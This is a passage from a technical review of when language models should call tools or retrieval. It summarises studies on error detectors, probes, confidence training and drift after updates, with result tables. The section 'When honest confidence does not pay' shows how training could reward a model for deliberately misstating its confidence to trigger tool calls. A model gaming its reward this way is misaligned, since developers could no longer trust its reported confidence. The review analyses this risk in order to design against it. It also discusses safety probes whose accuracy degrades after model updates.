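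The gates were less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained each gate on one question set and tested it on the others. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value, which they describe as strong transfer. But the gates' advantages over simple alternatives were also small. On TriviaQA, the maximum-entropy gate lost 4.8% on average, which would lower its accuracy from 0.650 to about 0.62, below the 0.636 achieved by never retrieving.

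After the move, predictions of the model's errors got worse more often than final accuracy did, and the gates tended to retrieve more. Final accuracy only partly reflects the worse predictions, because a gate that retrieves too often can lower accuracy only to the level of always retrieving.

### Models that choose for themselves

Large models that can call tools already decide when to call them, so a trained detector has to improve on those decisions. Wu and colleagues compared the models' decisions with fixed policies and with the best possible choice for each question. The table shows factual accuracy for the 500 descriptions of people, places and things. The random column is again the point on the line between never calling and always calling.

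| Model | Never | Always | Own choice | Share of calls | Random, same share | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
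| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.83 |

None of the seven models scored higher by choosing when to search than by always searching. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B chose clearly better than chance and saved many calls with a modest loss of accuracy. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the items and did no better than random searching would have. Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13.

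On other tasks, letting the model choose whether to search sometimes improved the score. On factual questions from real users, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 when it searched every time, and 0.57 when it chose. On the 314 short questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 when it chose, which was much better than always searching (0.57) but almost the same as never searching (0.65).

### A trained need estimator on a budget

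Wu and colleagues then trained a small neural network for each open model to predict need from the model's final hidden state before it answered. The prediction for each question came from a network that had not been trained on that question. With a budget of *K* calls, the system called the tool on the *K* questions where the network predicted need with the highest confidence, or on fewer if the network predicted need for fewer than *K* questions.

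The comparison policy lets the model make its own choices but keeps only its first *K* calls. This policy is easy to beat because a model that searches on almost every question uses up its budget on whichever questions come first, which is little better than choosing at random. The table gives the scores for the description task with a budget of 40%.

| Model | Random calls on 40% | Own choice | Need estimator |
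|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The estimator beat random calls by 0.03 to 0.05 for five models. For GPT-OSS-120B, it tied with the model's own choice, which used fewer calls (30%). For Mistral, it beat the model's own choice by 0.05 but was no better than random. Its AUROC for predicting when Mistral needed to search was 0.55, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing, so the gain over Mistral's own choice came entirely from more searching.

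The word problems with large numbers show why the gate must also be compared with never calling the tool. Mistral's score fell to 0.48 and then 0.43 as the estimator's budget rose from 20% to 40%. Random calls would have given about 0.47 and 0.42, so the estimator's choices were no worse than chance. The score fell because Mistral did worse with the calculator, scoring 0.52 when it never used it and 0.28 when it always did.

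Llama 3.2 3B is an even clearer case. On the same problems with a 20% budget, never using the calculator scored 0.18, higher than the estimator (0.17), random calls (0.15) and the model's own choice (0.14). The estimator would look successful if it were compared only with the last two.

The estimator also did worse than letting GPT-OSS-120B decide when to search on users' factual questions. Without a budget, it triggered a search on 68% of them and scored 0.50, compared with 0.57 when the model decided and 0.53 when it never searched. The model needed help with many of these questions, but searching often made its answers worse.

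A classifier that reads only the question is a simpler alternative to one that reads hidden states. Wu and colleagues retrained one from an earlier system, Adaptive-RAG, to predict need on the description task. For GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 0.71 while searching on 70% of items, the same score as searching at random at that rate. The need estimator scored 0.78 with about as many searches. It scored 0.76 in the main results, however, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between policies are weak evidence that one is better.

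### Weak predictors of benefit

Predicting benefit directly should avoid harmful searches, but the benefit estimators were too weak to do so reliably. Wu and colleagues trained one version on the question's hidden state and another on both the hidden state and a description of the tool. On the description task, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 across the six models. Adding the tool's description helped for some models and hurt for others.

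An estimator could rank questions reasonably well and still make poor decisions about when to search. For GPT-OSS-120B on users' questions, the first benefit estimator had an AUROC of 0.67 but triggered a search on 99% of them. It scored 0.46, while never searching would have scored 0.53. For Qwen3-30B-IT on the 314 short questions, the first version searched on 94% and scored 0.74, while the version with the tool's description searched on 5% and scored 0.34. Both ranked questions better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.76, so much of the difference in score probably came from each estimator's cutoff for searching.

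### Labels that are the same for every model

Some studies test only the decision to call a tool, not whether the final answer improves. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called MeCo in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*. The model first outputs "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool, and a probe scores the hidden state at that word. Correct "Yes" replies tend to score higher than incorrect ones, and correct "No" replies tend to score lower, so MeCo uses a separate threshold for each.

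To build the probe, Li and colleagues had a commercial language model write questions about tool use and replies to them. They then compared hidden states under instructions that encouraged good or poor self-assessment and found the main direction in which the two sets differed.

The table compares MeCo with the model's plain reply and with a threshold on the probability of "Yes". It shows the share of decisions that matched the labels on Metatool, an existing set of 1,040 questions. The model was given a short prompt without examples.

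| Model | Plain reply | Threshold on "Yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% |

MeCo's advantage depended heavily on the setting. With Llama 3 8B and a longer prompt that included reasons and examples, it beat the threshold by only 1.5 percentage points. After the model was fine-tuned on 4,000 examples of tool decisions, its plain reply to the short prompt was right 80.8% of the time, and MeCo raised this to 82.3%. For decisions about retrieval, the threshold alone raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 75%, and MeCo reached 76%.

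The study does not compare MeCo with fixed policies, and this omission matters where the labels are unbalanced. In one task from MeCa, a benchmark Li and colleagues also created, the model has to decide whether to use a particular tool, and the correct reply is "No" for two-thirds of the questions. With the longer prompt, MeCo raised one model's score from 42.3% to 66.7%, the same score a system would get by always replying "No".

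A deeper problem is that the labels do not measure what a given model needs. For the tool questions, Li and colleagues designed 500 fictional software services, generated questions that did or did not require them, and had people check the results. For retrieval, they labelled questions about common facts as needing no search and questions about recent news as needing one. They used the same labels for every model and did not check whether each model could answer the questions.

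GPT-4 Turbo's retrieval decisions matched 84% of the labels, compared with 86% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4 Turbo searched less often because it knew more recent facts. If it could answer the questions it didn't search for, the benchmark counted correct decisions as errors.

Shared labels make more sense for tasks that no model could do alone, such as booking a table or reading today's temperature. For facts and arithmetic, models differ too much in when they need a tool for one set of labels to be right for all of them, as the arithmetic tests by Cheng and colleagues showed.

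## Leaving the decision to the model

A developer can let the model decide when to call the tool instead of building a gate. A middle option is to train the model to state its confidence as a number and have a gate outside the model compare that number with a threshold.

### Calls that do not match the need

Cheng and colleagues tested how well four small open models make this choice. They offered each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. Under their strict label, a model needs the tool for a question if it fails at least one of ten runs without it. A mismatch is a needed call that the model did not make or a call that it made but did not need.

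| Questions and model | Needed the tool | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 31% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
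| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

If a model never called the tool, its mismatch would equal the share of questions that needed the tool. In seven of the eight rows, that would have been lower than the model's actual mismatch. Most of the models called the tool more often when they needed it, but Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator less often on problems that required it than on problems that didn't. The models also didn't consistently overuse or underuse tools. Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often and the search tool too rarely.

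### The effect of the ten-run label

The strict label counts a call as "needed" even for some questions that the model nearly always gets right, so some of these errors are less serious than they look. If calls are costly or the tool makes mistakes, answering such a question without the tool may be the right decision. Many of the 1,559 "needed" calls that Llama-3.2-3B did not make could be for questions like these.

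The unneeded calls are much stronger evidence. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 problems that it had solved ten times out of ten without it, and a looser definition of "unneeded" would only increase that number.

With five runs instead of ten, the share of arithmetic problems labelled as needing the tool falls from 40.6% to 33.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.4% to 10.2% for Qwen3-8B. Cheng and colleagues report the change in the labels but not in the mismatch. If the models called the tool on the relabelled problems as often as on those still labelled as needing it, the mismatch would fall to about 35% for Llama and rise to about 44% for Qwen. The number of runs therefore matters much less than the mismatch itself.

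### Between recognising a need and acting on it

A model might call the tool at the wrong times because it has no information about its own limits, or because it has that information but does not use it. To distinguish these explanations, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from the model's hidden states whether it needed the tool, and another to predict whether it would call the tool. Both probes worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but the first was weaker on TruthfulQA, where a question's difficulty is hard to judge from its wording.

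They then treated the need probe's output as the model's internal assessment and traced each question from actual need to assessment to action. In most mismatches, the assessment was right but the action contradicted it. This happened even when the probe's confidence was very high.

The two probes also relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden states just before the model began its reply. In Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular directions) was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. In two smaller models, pushing the hidden states along the action direction reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, so that direction does influence whether the model calls a tool. There is no such evidence that the model uses the need direction.

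The tracing seems to include questions that the probe was trained on, which would make the assessments look too accurate. A test on held-out questions avoids this problem. The system forced a tool call when the probe predicted that the model needed one and blocked it otherwise. The last column gives the approximate mismatch if the model never called the tool, based on all the questions.

| Questions and model | Model decides | Probe decides | Never call |
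|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 14.8% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7% | 15.9% | 28% |

On arithmetic, this suggests that most of the mismatch arises after the need for a tool is detectable. On TruthfulQA, more than half of the mismatch remained, so poor information about the need for a tool is a large part of the problem there. The test measured only whether calls matched the labels, not whether the final answers improved.

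Cheng and colleagues also had the models answer "yes" or "no" to whether they needed a tool before answering each question. On arithmetic, the replies correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23). On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B replied "no" for every question. The models mostly acted in line with their replies, but asking first changed whether they called the tool in 18% to 49% of cases.

### Overriding the model's choice

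*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reducing unnecessary tool calls in six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The 15 main types of task ranged from simple sums to questions about invented facts that a model could answer only with the tool. Without special instructions, the models made about one to two calls per task, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

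For their own method, they trained a logistic regression on the model's hidden states from 900 examples, which takes seconds on an ordinary processor. The system then started the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, depending on the regression's prediction. The table shows the average changes from the default.

| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy, in percentage points |
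|---|---|---|
| Told to use tools only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| Told that tools are expensive | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| The same, but reasoning about the need first | −1.00 | −19.7 |
| Probe chooses the opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 |

The probe saved about as many calls as the warning about expense but lost only a fifth as much accuracy. It also lets a developer adjust how often the model calls the tool, whereas each prompt gives only one rate. The reasoning result looks especially bad because the two Llama models often announced a tool call without making a valid one.

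The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, but the tasks made it unusually easy to tell when a tool was needed, because calculations with numbers in the trillions and questions about fictional people look different from easy tasks. Some models also did not follow the opening sentence, so the system had to force the format of their replies.

A model's choice to call a tool can depend on small changes in wording too. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that replacing a verb such as "write" with one such as "discuss" reliably changed a decision to call a tool into a decision not to. Such a replacement can also change what the user is asking for, but the result is still a reason for developers to test a model's tool use with their own prompts.

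### A reward for honest confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state its uncertainty and have a gate use that to decide whether to call the tool. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give a confidence score, *q*, after each answer. The reward is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

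Suppose an answer has a chance *r* of being right. The expected reward is:

*r*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *r*)*q*² = 2*rq* − *q*² = *r*² − (*q* − *r*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *r* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% or 40% gives 0.40. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is *r*², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

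Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proved this for an equivalent formula, which gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. They also show that not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence works. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports 50% confidence scores 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

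The squared-error formula is also the one that halved accuracy in the search experiment by Xuan and colleagues, perhaps partly because it rewards improvement on hard questions so little. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to *r*², while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Later work has kept the basic design, and *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's confidence in its reasoning.

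In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 after training. Average confidence fell from 87% to 40%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The improvement varied between question sets. On TriviaQA, ECE fell only from 0.242 to 0.211, because the model had become underconfident. Two results that appear to come from the same 500 questions also give different ECEs after training, 0.036 and 0.133.

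Rescaling the original model's confidence with a single temperature did worse than training (an ECE of 0.185 versus 0.036). But the original model got only 24.5% of those questions right, and temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence above 50% that far, so Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison.

Damani and colleagues compared trained confidence with outside detectors more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, then tested it on those questions and on six other question sets.

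| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to be right | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same model, with a probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| The same model, with a separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Model trained to state its confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The trained confidence was only slightly better than the separate classifier on familiar questions, but it ranked unfamiliar ones much better. When the training questions were mathematics problems, the classifier had the higher AUROC on similar problems (0.78 compared with 0.67). A good separate classifier can therefore match a trained model where developers have suitable labels, though it requires a second large model.

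### A marker during the reasoning

Guo and colleagues trained another version of the model to write an "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it.

With these rewards, using the marker lowers the reward by 1.5 points if the answer is right and raises it by 2 if the answer is wrong. For an answer with error probability *p*, the marker therefore raises the expected reward when 2*p* > 1.5(1 − *p*), which gives a threshold of 43%. An earlier set of rewards had a threshold of 80%, and the model trained with it used the marker less, as expected, on 40.0% of answers compared with 57.5%.

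In the full system, a probe on the hidden states around the first marker determined whether to retrieve documents. The system sent 15.1% of wrong answers to retrieval before training (128 of 848) and 88.2% after training (576 of 653). Of all the answers sent after training, 83.2% were wrong, which implies that the system also sent about 116 of the 447 right answers, or 26%. It retrieved for about 63% of all questions, so random retrieval at the same rate would have covered about 63% of the wrong answers.

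The true coverage may be lower than 88.2%. In another count for the same questions, the model marked 649 answers, and 499 of them were wrong. If the probe could send only marked answers, it could have caught at most 76% of the errors. The other 150 marked answers were right, and they made up about a third of all the right answers.

Both versions outperformed the original model in a retrieval test on 2,500 questions. The version with stated confidence answered 41.6% of the questions exactly right and retrieved for 48% of the questions, while the version with the marker answered 40.9% exactly right and retrieved for 61%. The original model got 25.9% exactly right without retrieval and 28.4% with retrieval every time.

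Better timing cannot account for all of this gain. On Natural Questions, the model with stated confidence scored 52.4% while retrieving for only 25% of the questions. The original model scored 29.2% without retrieval. For the gate alone to produce that difference, at least 93% of its retrievals would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The training must also have changed the answers themselves or how well they fitted the scoring. Testing the trained model with no retrieval and with constant retrieval would show how much the gate contributed.

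### Training the tool decision itself

*Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that decides whether to call a tool with one that only states its confidence. The researchers sampled several answers to each training question and measured the share that were correct. In the "implicit" version, they trained the model to answer directly when that share was above a threshold and to call the tool otherwise. In the "explicit" version, they trained the model to state its confidence, and the system called the tool if that confidence was below a threshold.

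Each system's score was its accuracy minus a penalty for tool calls. The penalty per call was equivalent to 0.2 correct answers for a calculator, 0.4 for document retrieval and 0.6 for a stronger reasoning model. The table shows this score for Llama 3.1 8B, with the share of questions that led to a call in brackets.

| Policy | Arithmetic | TriviaQA | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 63.0 (0%) | 62.5 (0%) | 51.4 (0%) |
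| Always call | 79.0 (100%) | 55.8 (100%) | 36.2 (100%) |
| Untrained model decides | 75.3 (75%) | 58.3 (78%) | 43.0 (50%) |
| Gate using agreement between samples | 72.8 (22%) | 69.0 (46%) | 54.6 (29%) |
| Implicit training | 87.7 (45%) | 74.2 (42%) | 59.8 (56%) |
| Explicit training | 86.5 (34%) | 71.0 (30%) | 58.1 (36%) |

Letting the untrained model choose worked worse than the better fixed policy on all three tasks. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models did no better by choosing when to search than by always searching. Both kinds of training helped a great deal. The implicit version was slightly ahead with Llama, but the explicit version was ahead on all three tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen, the gate based on agreement was only 1.2 points behind the explicit version on TriviaQA, though it needs several answers to each question.

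These tools were unrealistically accurate. Sun and colleagues note that the tools returned the correct answer, and always calling the tool gave 95.8% accuracy on TriviaQA. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn when it needs help, but hardly tests whether it can avoid a misleading tool.

Rewarding only correct decisions can make a model's uncertainty less useful. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to choose between answering, calling a tool, asking the user for more information and saying it could not help. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own words high probability. The perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training and by 70.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning, so low perplexity became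 a much weaker sign of a correct decision.

The TRUST method multiplies the reward for the decision by a number between 0 and 1. This number is 0.5 if right and wrong decisions have the same average perplexity, 0.73 if the average for right decisions is 0.1 lower, and 0.27 if it is 0.1 higher. The reward is therefore highest when the model makes the right choice and is less certain of the wrong ones.

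| Training | Decision accuracy | Overlap | Unsupported tool calls | Wrongly answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 34.5% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 70.2% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 35.3% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

TRUST kept the original separation between right and wrong decisions but did not improve it. It produced about three times as many unsupported tool calls as ordinary training, but far fewer wrong direct answers. Whether that is better overall depends on the cost of a call. The labels were the same for every model, so the test cannot show whether the model learned its own limits.

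### Who can change the threshold

With an outside gate, developers can inspect and change the threshold directly. If calls become more expensive, they can raise the threshold immediately and use logged scores to see which past decisions would have changed. With implicit training or the marker, the model has learned the threshold, so adjusting to a new price requires another round of training.

When a model states its confidence, the threshold for calling a tool stays outside the model, but adjusting it may give only coarse control over tool use. In one test, the Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained gave only seven different confidence values. Moving the threshold between two neighbouring values has no effect, and moving it past one can change the decision for many questions at once.

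Retraining also takes far more compute than fitting a probe. The marker version needed supervised training on 11,000 questions, followed by about 215 steps of reinforcement learning on two H100 GPUs. This is modest for an 8-billion-parameter model, but larger models need more compute, and a company that rents a closed model may be unable to retrain it.

Training can also damage other abilities. Damani and colleagues found that a short round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning gave the best calibration on mathematics but reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, from 50.9% without it. Any retraining also requires collecting new labels.

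For most developers, an outside gate is the better starting point. Training becomes more attractive when the model handles many kinds of question, because the trained confidence stayed more reliable on unfamiliar ones, or when writing a draft or sampling several answers before each decision would take too much time or compute. Even then, stated confidence with an outside threshold is easier to correct than a decision built into the model.

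### When honest confidence does not pay

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that the stated confidence affects only the confidence reward. If the stated confidence also triggers a tool during training, the model may get more total reward by misstating it.

Suppose a tool call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points, so the gate calls the tool when stated confidence is below 60%. In band B, the model is right 70% of the time alone and 83% of the time with the tool. Training gives the confidence reward for the draft, plus 1 point if the final answer is right. If stated confidence is an accurate 70%, the gate does not call the tool, and the expected total is 0.49 + 0.70 = 1.19. If stated confidence is 59%, the expected confidence reward falls by only 0.01, but the tool raises the expected total to about 1.31. Training would therefore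 lead the model to understate its confidence and trigger a call that isn't worthwhile, since it raises accuracy by only 13 points.

Subtracting 0.20 from the reward for each call lowers the second total to about 1.11, so the model again earns more by reporting its confidence honestly. This works only if the gate's threshold suits the question. If the tool is unusually helpful on some topic, the model can still gain by understating its confidence there. The call might be worthwhile, but the stated confidence would no longer be the chance that the draft is right, so developers could not reuse it with another tool or call penalty. It is safer to train the confidence on runs in which it cannot trigger a call, and to connect it to the gate only afterwards.

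## When the error estimates are poor

Error estimates can be poor in two ways. A detector may rank questions well but attach the wrong probabilities to them, or it may give the same low score to right and wrong answers. Recalibration can correct only the first problem.

### What each fault costs

In the example of 1,000 questions, a deduction of 0.05 right answers for each tool call puts the threshold at 18%. An accurate detector then sends bands B and C to the tool, for a total of 845 right answers, or 820 after the deduction.

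If the detector estimates an 8% chance of error for band B instead of 30%, as in the earlier calibration example, the gate skips band B and the number of right answers falls to 806. Recalibration would recover all the lost answers.

Now suppose the estimate for band B is accurate, but 60 of the 180 wrong answers in band C get the same score as band A. This could happen if the model has learned some false facts and repeats them confidently, a problem that also limits selective prediction. The gate lets these 60 answers through, and the number of right answers falls to 809. Recalibration would set the low-scoring group's estimated chance of error to 16% (90 errors in 560 answers). That is still below the threshold, so the gate would make the same decisions.

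| Detector | Calls | Right answers | Right answers minus call costs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 500 | 845 | 820 | 0.87 |
| Reports 8% for band B | 200 | 806 | 796 | 0.87 |
| The same, recalibrated | 500 | 845 | 820 | 0.87 |
| Scores 60 errors as band A | 440 | 809 | 787 | 0.74 |
| The same, recalibrated | 440 | 809 | 787 | 0.74 |

The two faults lower accuracy by almost the same amount, so accuracy alone won't tell developers which one they have, but the AUROC will.

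Recalibration could help with the 60 hidden errors if a call cost less than about 0.04. Below that cost, it is worth calling the tool on all 560 low-scoring questions, which would fix 54 answers and spoil 33. At a cost of 0.05, only a better detector would help, perhaps one that adds a second score that distinguishes some of the 60 errors from the correct answers.

### Pricing a wrong decision

Corollary 3.2 of Jitkrittum and colleagues gives the cost of any gate's mistakes compared with the best possible gate. Let *g* be the expected gain from calling the tool on a question, so a call is worthwhile when *g* is greater than *c*. If the gate skips a worthwhile call, it forgoes *g* and saves *c*, so it loses *g* − *c*. If it makes a call that isn't worthwhile, it pays *c* and gets only *g*, so it loses *c* − *g*. In both cases:

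cost of a wrong decision = |*g* − *c*|

A correct decision costs nothing. Averaging over all questions gives the excess risk, which counts errors plus the cost of calls.

In band B, *g* is 0.13, so each skipped call loses 0.08. Over 300 questions, the loss is 24, which is the difference between 820 and 796 in the table. For each of the 60 hidden errors, *g* is 0.60 and the loss is 0.55, for a total of 33.

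The loss from a wrong decision therefore grows with distance from the threshold. Skipping the tool for all of band C would lose 0.48 a question, or 96 in total. That is more than skipping it for band B would lose, although band C has only two-thirds as many questions. The formula also applies to unnecessary calls. In band A, *g* is −0.03, so calling the tool on all 500 questions would lose 40, more than skipping it for band B.

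### Unfamiliar questions

A detector trained where errors are rare tends to underestimate risk on harder questions, and one trained where errors are common tends to overestimate it on easier ones. Suppose the model got 5% of the detector's training questions wrong but gets 30% of a new set wrong. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before, the odds of an error on any question are higher by a factor of:

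(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 8.1

An estimate of 10% should then be about 48%. This correction adds the same constant to every log-odds score, so Platt scaling can learn it from a modest number of labelled questions.

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven methods for marking unsupported words in a text and found both kinds of bias. They used 6,461 examples from six tasks, including summaries, translations and answers to questions. One detector was trained on RAGTruth, whose summaries contain few unsupported words, and it marked too few in other summaries. Its F1 score was 0.835 on RAGTruth summaries but 0.357 on summaries by older systems, in which 47% of the words were unsupported. Another detector, PsiloQA, was trained on examples of which 96% contained errors, and it marked too many words. Its F1 score was 0.556 on a question set where a third of the words were unsupported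 and 0.072 on one where only 4% were.

Some of this contrast may come from the scoring, which seems to give a detector credit for marking nothing in an error-free answer. That would favour cautious detectors wherever errors are rare. Still, GPT-5-mini, a general model with no special training, was more consistent than the RAGTruth detector. When prompted to reason before marking errors, it scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on every task, while the RAGTruth detector ranged from 0.35 to 0.87. Their averages were close, at 0.498 for GPT-5-mini and 0.518 for the RAGTruth detector.

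Unfamiliar questions can also change which system is better. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained two image classifiers on 500 pictures of some categories and 50 of others, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger classifier did better on the rare categories. A gate trained on both classifiers' errors learned to send those pictures to the larger classifier, and did better than a gate based only on the small classifier's confidence.

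If the ranking itself gets worse, the detector needs training on the new questions. *UT-ACA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for long documents. The model drafts each token after reading a few retrieved blocks of text, and a detector decides whether to discard the token and try again with more blocks. The detector was initially trained only on invented biographies. Further training on 900 examples from a question-answering benchmark raised the system's score on that benchmark from 14.7 to 19.3 with documents of about 16,000 tokens, and from 14.4 to 23.1 with documents half as long.

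The model read slightly less text after this training, so the gain came from choosing better when to read more. With a larger reading allowance, it gained 4.5 points on the longer documents and almost nothing on the shorter ones. The 900 examples were also shorter versions of the test task, which is about as favourable as retraining data can be.

Without labels, it is hard to predict whether the estimates will be too high or too low. In the comparison of 35 retrieval methods, for instance, the gates tended to retrieve more on unfamiliar question sets, which wastes calls but limits how often they skip a retrieval that was needed.

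### A changed model

A new version of the model may be more accurate, which would make the old error estimates too high. If an update halved the error rate in every band of the example, band B's rate would fall from 30% to 15%. A detector that still estimated 30% would send those questions to the tool, adding about 9 right answers at a cost of 15.

Model updates cause a second problem for probes because they change the hidden states that a probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes that detect things like private information or a model's refusal to answer. Some lost accuracy after fine-tuning, but new probes trained on the updated hidden states recovered most of the loss. The model still represented the same distinction, but in a different direction from the one the old probe read. Fine-tuning for privacy did the most harm to the privacy probes, while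 safety training left the refusal probe fairly stable.

Even a small update may therefore require a new probe, and developers need a rule for deciding when to replace the old one. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 5 points on the same prompts. Developers also need to check the gate's threshold, since every score can move up or down without changing the ranking that AUROC measures.

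Some updates do little harm to the threshold. Das and Fioretto had found that probes became less accurate at most layers when Qwen2.5-7B was updated to its instruction-tuned version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined the same update and found that the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold stayed within a factor of two of its original value. For a gate, though, doubling the false alarms could add many unnecessary tool calls.

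A detector that reads only the answer's text avoids the problem of shifting hidden states. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that was trained on mathematical answers from GPT-4o-mini and also worked well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B.

Another option is to have a separate, unchanging model read the answers and to put the probe on that model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did this for answers from six models. Its combined score, which added another detector's output to the probe's, had an AUROC between 0.858 and 0.934 on each model's answers. But all six models had supplied training answers, so these figures don't show how well the method would work on a new model. Pooling the answers raised the AUROC to 0.924, from an average of 0.896, because the models' error rates ranged from 9% to 56% and telling weak models from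 strong ones raises a pooled AUROC. For the same reason, developers who compare detectors before and after a model update should avoid pooling answers from the two versions.

### A changed tool

When only the tool changes, the estimates of *p* remain accurate but the threshold becomes wrong. Suppose a fault in a search engine halves its fix rate and doubles its harm rate. The threshold in the example should rise from 18% to about 44%, which excludes band B. If the gate keeps calling the tool in band B, those 300 calls fix 27 answers and spoil 30. If the tool improves instead, the old threshold is too high and the gate makes too few calls. Measuring the fix and harm rates again and recalculating the threshold corrects either error.

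A gate can also track the tool's recent results. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) studied the equivalent problem for human experts, whose accuracy may fall when they get tired. They trained a classifier to sort photographs into 10 categories or pass them to a simulated expert. The expert's accuracy varied over 50 steps, following the records of three real people. A gate with no information about time was right on 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of photographs with the three experts. A gate that used the sequence and the expert's latest known result was right on 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%.

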